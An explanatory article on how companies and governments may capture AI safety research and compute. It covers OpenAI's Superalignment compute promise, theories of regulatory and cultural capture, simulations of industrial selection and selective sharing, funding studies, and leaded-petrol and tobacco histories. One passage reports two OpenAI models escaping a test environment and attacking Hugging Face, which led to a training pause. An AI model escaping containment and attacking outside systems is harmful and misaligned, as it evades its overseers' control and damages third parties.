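# Capture of AI safety research and redirected computing power by companies and governments

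## What capture means and what could be captured

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Much of it consists of experiments on large models, which require money, access to the models, and compute (the processing capacity used to train, test and run AI). A few companies and governments control most of these resources. Capture happens when these companies and governments, or anyone else with influence over the people who run the research, steer work done for the public towards a narrower interest. The term comes from the study of government regulators, and scholars have argued over its meaning for more than fifty years.

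OpenAI's Superalignment team is an early example of how much safety research can depend on who allocates compute. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems smarter than themselves, and publicly promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but the sources said its leadership routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote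 after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first with the bulk at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It later said it was keeping the commitment, which by then it described as covering safety work across the whole company.

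### Telling capture from influence

Whether that episode counts as capture depends on the definition. The most usable one for AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Under this definition, regulatory capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and that outcome must result from industry influence on policymakers through some particular channel. A bad rule that officials write without any company's help is therefore not capture, and neither is lobbying that changes nothing or leads to a better law. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about their own models that officials don't.

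Wei and colleagues' test covers only government policy, but research programmes, safety evaluators and public computing centres also exist to serve the public and can be captured too. Capture here therefore means steering a public-interest activity, through influence over those who run it, so that it serves a narrow interest at the public's expense. The wider definition matters most for universities. Wei and colleagues treat academics as intermediaries, so under their test a company that skews a laboratory's agenda has captured something only if the laboratory then sways policy. Under the wider definition, skewing the agenda is enough if the public loses by it.

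In the Superalignment case, the channel is clear, because the executives who controlled the chips refused the team's requests for them. The outcome is harder to judge. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke a promise and some research stalled, but they did not establish where the chips went instead. Leike blamed "shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, responded with a view of safety that put rigorous testing of models under development ahead of theoretical work on future ones, and someone could believe in good faith that the compute did more good on that testing. It is also debatable whether a team inside a company, using the company's own chips, is a public-interest activity, though the public pledge is the best reason to think it is. The case looks like a reasonably well-documented failure to deliver the promised compute, with capture suspected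 but not established.

It is hard to say what "the public interest" is in AI regulation generally. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should aim for, they got 14 distinct goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The others included innovation, fairness, privacy, competitiveness and legal certainty, and these goals conflict. A rule that delays a model's release may prevent harm but slow innovation, and someone who cares mostly about innovation could call it capture, so the accusation is easy to make. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that make it, and they point to Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of the ride-for-hire trade. The literature partly avoids the problem by citing outcomes that almost everybody considers bad, such as catastrophic accidents,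 financial crashes and monopolies. Research has few outcomes that are so clearly bad. A suppressed finding would be one, but a question that nobody was ever funded to study is much harder to cite as evidence.

### Strong, weak and cultural capture

In the classic theory of capture, from 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because licences and standards keep out rivals who can't afford to meet them. Most people who warn of capture in AI policy have this version in mind. But the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared rules that were too weak or no rules at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those interviewees thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a training run costs a billion dollars.

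*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, distinguishes strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, special interests influence a regulator so heavily that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a replacement agency and policy. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that the regulator does, but the public still benefits from having it. The distinction is also useful for research. A university group that accepts a company's chips and avoids awkward questions about that company may still produce more useful safety work than it could without the chips. That would be weak capture, and shutting the group down would make things worse. Much of the argument about industry-funded research is about whether the capture is strong or weak.

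The term "cultural capture" is associated with the legal scholar James Kwak, who argued that financial regulators can come to see things as bankers do because they identify with them, look up to them or move in the same circles. It requires no bribe or promise of a job. In AI, experts in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews worried about the status of technology executives and engineers, though none suggested that regulators had come to identify with the industry. One did worry about auditors, who speak at the same events as the companies whose systems they assess. Cultural capture is the hardest kind to establish with a two-part test, because the influence leaves little trace and the people affected sincerely hold their views. Many interviewees thought targeted remedies for it were largely hopeless.

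### Money, compute and the aims of public projects

Companies or governments could capture research money, computing power, and control over the aims of public projects. Whoever pays for work on AI risk can choose which questions researchers study. Public projects such as a government safety institute or a national computing centre have a written mission, which someone can rewrite.

The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip working for one hour. Analysts often count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. At full use, that would be roughly 41 million GPU-hours a day. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI used about 10% to 15% at the end of 2025.

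OpenAI's 20% promise applied to the compute it had secured by July 2023. A fifth of 103,000 H100-equivalents is about 21,000, or a little over 1% of what the company had in 2025. (The real figure could be higher, since "secured" may have included chips on order.) OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise in full while devoting far less than a fifth of its 2025 compute to it.

An AI company has three main uses for its chips. Capability research makes models more powerful, and includes the huge training runs that produce new ones. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm. Serving customers means running finished models to answer their requests, which brings in the revenue. Chip time spent on one use is not available for the others, and Gan (2026) built an economic model on that constraint in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's model, extra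 compute for safety has to come either from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer to reach each new level.

Idle chips could make the choice easier, but there are few to spare. The biggest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and even that would not buy enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of that is about $100 million, so even small changes in how the spending is divided involve a lot of money.

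Outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and all research and training. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies publish how they allocate compute, and it gave a snapshot of its own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A compute share is therefore a poor measure of total safety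 effort. This one also covers only a single week and depends on how the company classified its own work. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

Safety work isn't easy to sort, either. Some safety research also makes models more capable, a side effect known as spillover. Other safety work is closer to running costs. For example, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computation being monitored, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

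That estimate came out of an episode in which OpenAI moved resources towards safety. In July 2026 two of its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. 刘 reported that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. They had no evidence that this had happened at OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could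 tell a real safety pause from an excuse. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean want companies to make such shifts deliberately and under audit, to slow the arrival of more powerful AI, and explain how in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

Both companies and governments could capture AI safety research and redirected computing power. Companies, especially those that already lead the AI industry or supply its chips and cloud services, stand to gain from light regulation, favourable research and safety programmes that also improve their products. A government can use a safety institute or a public computing centre to serve its security services, its favoured companies or the party in power, while claiming to act in the national interest. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI industry's hold on AI research today with a precedent for state capture,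 the US military's dominance over science during the Cold War.

### Two attempts to map capture in AI

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

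Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It means trying to decide which problems policymakers talk about, for instance by arguing that regulation would let China win. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, academic capture in 10, and information management, which mostly means withholding facts about models, in 9. As examples of academic capture, interviewees described companies funding laboratories, and researchers depending on industry for computing power. One interviewee thought this led to research that was useful to whoever owned the infrastructure.

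These are counts of interviews, not measures of how often each channel is used or how much harm it does. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have suggested some channels to the interviewees. But interviews can uncover influence that leaves no public record, such as private dinners and the deference officials show to a well-known executive. People who cite the study as evidence of capture should also mention that most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many were worried about the level of industry influence. This was in early 2024, when there was little AI regulation to capture.

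Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political contributions to "ethics washing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what they call elusion of law, meaning violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Governments featured prominently in the articles, which contained ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry. In four of those cases, a public official held a stake in a company while in office.

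The share of articles showing signs of capture depends heavily on who picked them. The researchers took 25 articles from their own discussions, out of a pool chosen because it concerned regulation and capture. They sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage of AI regulation around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and all 11 articles with no sign of capture came from Reuters. Even the Reuters articles represent coverage of AI regulation only during a few busy periods.

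Agreement between readers was also low at first. Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped whatever they could not agree on. That is a reasonable way to handle interpretive material, but another team could easily have reached a total far from 249. Some labels also assume a judgment. "Misinterpret laws", for example, can cover a company's disputed reading of copyright law that may turn out to be right.

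More fundamentally, the study counts channels but doesn't test outcomes, so it supplies only half of what Wei and colleagues require. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the extent of capture or link any mechanism to a regulatory result, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat the matter as an emergency. They may be right, but the 249 instances can't establish it. The count supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that the tactics are varied, that they often occur together, and that governments frequently take part.

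Both studies focus on companies' influence over policy. Birhane and colleagues treat governments mainly as accomplices of industry, and Wei and colleagues left other special interests out of scope, so neither study provides much evidence about a state that captures a research programme for its own ends. The two sets of counts are also not interchangeable. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13 of 17 interviews, while lobbying appeared in about two of the 75 Reuters articles, most likely because insiders see much lobbying that never makes the news.

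## How funding can tilt research without dishonest researchers

Wei and colleagues' interviewees talked about academic capture in terms of companies funding laboratories and supplying them with computing power. Neither involves faking results. A funder can change what a field believes even if every researcher runs and reports studies honestly, because the funder influences which studies are done and which ones people hear about.

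### How a funder shapes a field

A funder's influence starts with the choice of research question. A company whose product may be harmful can pay for sound research on some other cause of the same harm. For example, Coca-Cola funded extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial distraction" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, and they also see it in research on misinformation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and "nudges" meant to stop users from sharing undesirable posts. Such studies may be sound, but they treat the user's behaviour as the problem rather than the platform's design.

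The funder also chooses researchers. There are usually several respectable ways to study a disputed question, so a company can fund people whose method already suits its interests and then leave them to work without interference. The grant pays for equipment and students, which lead to more papers, and people with many papers tend to get promotions, journal editorships and seats on advisory panels. Any funder with an interest in the answer can do this, including a foundation whose money comes from AI shares.

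Researchers may depend on a company for data and tools as well as money. Facebook agreed to share data with academics through a programme called Social Science One, but the academics waited almost two years for it. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check Facebook's against. In a later collaboration, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

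Finally, a company can choose which of its results to publicise. Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people cope with grief, live longer and vote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but object that the company's internal research on harms, some of which became public only through leaks, is missing from the same literature.

### A worked example

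A funder can greatly affect a field's results just by choosing which researchers to pay. Suppose researchers use two methods to test AI models for a dangerous flaw. Method A finds the flaw in 60% of studies and method B in 20%. With 50 studies of each, 30 of the A studies and 10 of the B studies report the flaw, or 40% overall. A company then pays for 100 more studies by method B. Twenty of these report the flaw, so the overall share falls to 60 out of 200, or 30%, even though every study is honest and neither method has changed. If the company keeps paying for method B, the share will approach 20%.

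A reader who just counts papers will be misled into concluding that the flaw is rarer than people used to think, even though sorting the studies by method still gives 60% and 20%.

The example leaves open which method is right. If method A raises many false alarms, the company's money has moved the literature closer to the truth. To call this capture, a critic needs to show that the company funds the method that suits it and give some reason to think that method is worse at finding what the public needs to know.

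### Industrial selection

In heart medicine, the favoured method was much worse. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the case to introduce industrial selection. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists hoped that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, was cautious about it, and the research team around Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth, who was more enthusiastic, measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks instead of years.

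Drug companies funded Morganroth and others who used similar methods, and their measure slowly became the standard, even among researchers the companies didn't fund. When another funded researcher found that the drugs might have deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before the companies funded him, and that many company-funded researchers helped to lead the 1989 trial.

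To address the objection that money must have influenced these researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which it can't. Twenty simulated researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for giving the drug. In each round, each researcher tries whichever option they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. They do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

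Each researcher measures success a little differently, so the drug looks better under some methods than others. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of one who remains. Each remaining researcher's chance of being copied equals their share of the trials. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. Funded researchers run more trials per round, so their colleagues see more of their data and newcomers are more likely to copy them.

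Even modest funding made the simulated field significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger grants made it less likely still. When everybody used the same method, company money had no such effect, because the company had nobody to select. (Variety in methods had a cost of its own in this model, since it sometimes led the field astray even without a company.)

Industrial selection therefore requires researchers who use different methods, a system that rewards output, and a funder who is free to choose whom to fund. AI safety research probably meets all three conditions. Researchers have no settled way of testing a model for dangerous behaviour, universities reward publications, and companies decide whom they fund.

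Public money doesn't necessarily help. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded every researcher whose output passed a threshold. Researchers with company grants passed it more easily, so the agency amplified the company's choices. In the worked example, method B accounts for 150 of the 200 studies after the company's grants, so an agency that funded research in proportion to output would give method B three-quarters of its money.

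The simulated field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging a researcher's output. But a real agency can do this only if it knows who funded each trial. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's list of funded researchers and fellows, but only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged the company's funding. Comparing people with papers is crude, but it suggests that many ties go unreported.

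The model assumes that the company knows in advance how favourable each researcher's method is, which no real company could. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes this assumption. Its simulated company funds some of 100 researchers, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund the ones whose conclusions it likes. The company still disrupts the consensus, and when methods vary a lot it can push the whole field to the wrong answer.

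Suppose the company funds 50 studies using method A and 50 using method B, and renews only the grants whose studies found no flaw. It renews 20 grants for method A and 40 for method B. After another round, 8 and 32 are left, so method B has 80% of the grants, even if nobody at the company knows what method B is. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations, a second funder that gave out money at random weakened this effect but did not always remove it.

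### Selective sharing

A company can also influence the audience for research without changing the research itself. The tobacco industry did this by circulating independent studies that suited it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy, called selective sharing. Scientists in the model compare an established option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, for example 55% of the time. Those who favour the new option keep testing it, and all the scientists update their beliefs on the results they see. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new option and run no tests. They learn about it from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who shares only the results in which the new option did badly.

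Misleading results turn up by chance. A study with ten trials of something that works 55% of the time has about a 26% chance of recording fewer than five successes. If twenty scientists each run one such study, about five will get misleading results, all honestly obtained. With 100 trials per study, about 13% of studies are misleading, and with 1,000 trials, fewer than one in a thousand are.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's confidence in the truth changes each round roughly like this:

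new confidence = old confidence × S × P

S is the effect of hearing from scientists and is always above 1, while P is the effect of the propagandist and is always below 1. If S were 1.10 and P were 0.85, their product would be 0.935, and policymakers would lose 6.5% of their confidence in the truth in that round even while the scientists were becoming surer of it. (Both factors shift as beliefs change, so the formula is only an approximation.)

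Under many settings, the scientists reached the right answer while the policymakers became almost certain of the wrong one. The propagandist did best when the difference between the options was small, when studies were small, and when each policymaker listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often made matters worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from.

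Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who ran its own studies and published only the favourable ones. This misled policymakers too, especially when the propagandist split its budget into many tiny studies, but it was often less effective than selectively sharing other people's results, which is also cheaper and harder to detect. When they replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by always reporting one study from each side, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they had seen all the studies.

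The policymakers in this model are rather naive. They take every result at face value and never wonder why one source always reports the same kind of result. A real official might, at least if the source were recognisably a company. The model therefore shows that selective sharing can work on people who reason well about the evidence they see, but not how often it works in practice.

Industrial selection also gives a propagandist more material. In the worked example, the company's grants raise the number of studies that found no flaw from 60 to 140, and the company can circulate any of them.

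### Evidence from AI research

It is easy to show that companies pay AI researchers, harder to show that the money changes what the researchers study, and hardest to show that it changes their findings.

The best-known count of payments, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), is now mostly of historical interest. It searched for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies to computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received such money at some point in their careers. Among the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received it, or 32 when graduate funding and past employment were included.

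These figures are evidence only of financial ties. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of 118 of the 267 professors, and those with detailed CVs online may not be typical. Of the 83 professors working on any kind of AI whose funding was known, 48 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among the ethics researchers, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare the work of funded and unfunded professors, so they could not have detected whether funding shifted topics or biased results.

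Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funding, focusing on 2018 to 2022. About 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

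This is again a correlation, here between type of funding and citations, and it was weak, at 0.13. It fits the industrial selection model, in which funded researchers become more influential. But it would also fit if companies back people who were already doing well, or fund tools that everybody then has to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. The "insularity" in the paper's title was not limited to company-funded work. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but publicly funded papers and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more. Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine whether the papers' conclusions favoured the companies.

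The most useful evidence for a shift of topic comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research with the help of an AI model. They credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, which left the equivalent of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

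Company research concentrated increasingly on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation, most of it before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas where they thought products already in use posed high risks. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table gives their counts and shows each one as a share of the group's total output.

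| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion and other behavioural risks | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

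The companies lag clearly behind the universities in medicine, misinformation and finance. They published nine papers on medicine and eight on misinformation, but at the universities' rate they would have published about 23 on each. On behavioural risks, both groups published equally little for their size. On accuracy, which includes models making things up, the companies published proportionally twice as much. They also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% against the universities' 12%. Strauss and colleagues describe companies as severely neglecting the risks of products in use. Their counts support that for some areas, but in others the universities neglected those risks just as much.

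The keyword search is also imprecise. Only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety and reliability research, so most of them were probably about using AI in medicine rather than its dangers. The count covers only published work, so it misses companies' private research.

Strauss and colleagues found a difference in topics and, at the companies, a shift over time. They did not test for biased results, and they can't say for certain what caused the shift. They blame commercial incentives, but also a philosophy that ranks unlikely catastrophes above everyday harms, which a person can hold without any commercial motive. A company that picks topics for its own staff also hasn't captured a public activity. Industrial selection would appear within universities as a difference between researchers with company grants and those without, and Strauss and colleagues did not separate the two groups.

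AI safety research still uncomfortably resembles the research on the heart drugs. Testing a model in a laboratory is quick, like counting irregular heartbeats. Finding out what a chatbot does to its users over a year is slow and requires data that the company holds. If laboratory tests understate the harm, research that relies on them will be too reassuring. Strauss and colleagues argue that models often behave differently in use than in laboratory tests, but they did not measure whether the tests understate harm.

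The nearest thing to evidence of biased results comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta researchers used a lenient statistical threshold (p < 0.1) in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter one. It found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for testing many outcomes raised the p-value to 0.076, so the collaboration treated the effect as not significant, although 0.076 would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

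This may be innocent, since the correction is good practice and teams can reasonably set different thresholds. Another of their examples is harder to excuse. During the election research, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced such content on its platforms, and the published research did not mention them. A study done under those conditions could easily give too favourable a picture of a platform's normal effects. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate an argument and did not measure how common such problems are. Most of the examples concern Meta, and none shows a biased finding about the safety of an AI model.

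### Whether companies study what the public needs

Companies can reply that they concentrate on alignment because they are the ones who can do it. Figures cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) support this reply, although the paper's concern is the independence of universities. Industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. Changing how a frontier model is trained requires the model, the chips and the engineers. The companies' safety research has also been influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for it than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues tracked.

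A defender of the companies could also argue that alignment research may be what the public most needs. If a future model could escape human control, a method that prevented it would be worth more than many papers on misleading adverts, and the public would lose nothing if the companies also profited from it.

This reply works better for some of the neglected topics than for others. It works well for accuracy, where customers and the public want the same thing and the companies have done plenty of research. It is reasonable for medicine and misinformation, since universities have hospitals and social scientists and did take on more of that work. Copyright is mostly a legal dispute, so we can learn little about safety from its near-absence in the technical literature.

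A lack of expertise can't explain why companies publish so little on persuasion and addictive use, because they hold the records of how people use their products and know more about it than anybody. Strauss and colleagues counted only six company papers on behavioural risks, and none from companies or universities on addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots, although the chatbot company Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over both. These counts could mean that companies don't want to produce evidence for the people suing them, or that their researchers sincerely think these harms are small compared with losing control of AI.

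If alignment deserves priority, companies have a reason to put their own researchers on it, but not to keep usage records from outsiders who want to study something else. Companies have other reasons to withhold the records, including their users' privacy and the risk of being sued over what the records contain. Strauss and colleagues propose addressing these concerns with privacy-protected access for approved researchers and legal protection for companies that take part.

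## How the lead, tobacco and drug industries shaped research on their own products

The evidence from AI covers only a few years, and hardly any of it tests whether company money has changed what researchers find. The lead, tobacco and drug industries have much longer records, which historians, courts and medical reviewers have examined closely. All three paid for research on their own products but influenced it in different ways.

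### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley of GM replied that the company had considered it seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken" (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

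GM then looked for scientists to study leaded gasoline. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, turned the company down because he wanted more freedom than it offered. The US Bureau of Mines agreed to a contract that gave GM control over the results and the timing of their release. The Bureau exposed animals to exhaust fumes and reported in October 1924 that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

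That same month, workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery went violently insane, and at least five died. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom GM had hired to investigate hazards at the plants, promised there that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. He argued that until then, nobody should give up such a useful product on the basis of opinion. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this standard put the burden of proof on the critics. One doctor at the conference proposed, without success, that companies should instead withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous.

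Kehoe's rule could protect the public only if somebody independent studied ordinary exposure in the street, about which the critics had little evidence. The conference asked for an inquiry paid for "exclusively out of public funds". The resulting committee had a few months, and one of its members estimated the public's exposure from a test by the Ethyl Corporation, the company that GM and Standard Oil had formed to sell the additive. In that test, 70% of the lead supposedly stayed in the engine. The committee found no good grounds for a ban at the time, but it warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service then refused to pay for more research and took Kehoe's advice to leave it to the industry.

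Kehoe led that research for the next four decades. The industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his studies and paid his salary except for one dollar a year, which the university paid. He was also Ethyl's medical director. He once boasted that his laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject", and according to Kovarik, independent research stalled for about 40 years.

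In Kehoe's experiments, volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead for months or years. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, that the body got rid of lead about as fast as it took it in, and that lead was harmless below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. He thought the public was far below this threshold. But the people he studied already lived surrounded by industrial lead, so the levels he considered natural were the result of contamination.

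Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), noticed the problem while using meteorites to estimate the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, so he developed much cleaner methods, which also let him estimate how much lead there had been before industry. In 1965 he calculated that typical Americans had at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their blood. He put the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air had about 1 microgram, which was 2,000 times that level but only 1% of the 100 micrograms that Kehoe had estimated was safe. Patterson also argued that lead could do harm well before it caused the obvious symptoms that Kehoe looked for.

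Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and called him "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, and members of Caltech's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Patterson found other support, and later measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed his results. Leaded petrol was off the US market by 1986. Nriagu estimated that Americans had burned over 6 million tons of lead in petrol by then.

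In the 1920s the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial endorsing the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was secretly a consultant to the manufacturers, as the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz revealed some 60 years later. Rosner (2026) testifies for plaintiffs in pollution lawsuits, so he is not neutral, but the journal's editors found in their own archive that Hayhurst had sat on the editorial committee.

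This is a very clear case of captured research. A public agency let the lead industry research the central question, on the advice of the industry's own doctor, and the public breathed exhaust from leaded gasoline for decades.

### Tobacco

The tobacco companies never controlled research on smoking as fully as the lead industry controlled research on lead. By the early 1950s, independent scientists had already linked cigarettes to lung cancer. In January 1954 the companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a newspaper advertisement that promised to support research on tobacco and health. The strategy came from John Hill of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt's account of Hill's reasoning, which was that sponsoring medical research would make the industry look responsible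 and imply that the existing studies were inadequate.

The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its last scientific director, Harmon McAllister, described its work in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*, his testimony for the companies in a federal lawsuit. Between 1954 and 1999, the council awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions. It spent about $317 million in all, and the research led to at least 6,400 publications, many in leading journals such as *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

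According to McAllister, a board of scientists rated the applications, the scientific director followed its advice closely, and company executives did not pick the projects. The council's organisers had chosen the first board, which chose the first director, Clarence Cook Little. Little was an eminent cancer researcher who had once run what is now the American Cancer Society. He was one of the first scientists to identify genetics as a possible factor in cancer, so a programme under him was always likely to study causes other than cigarettes.

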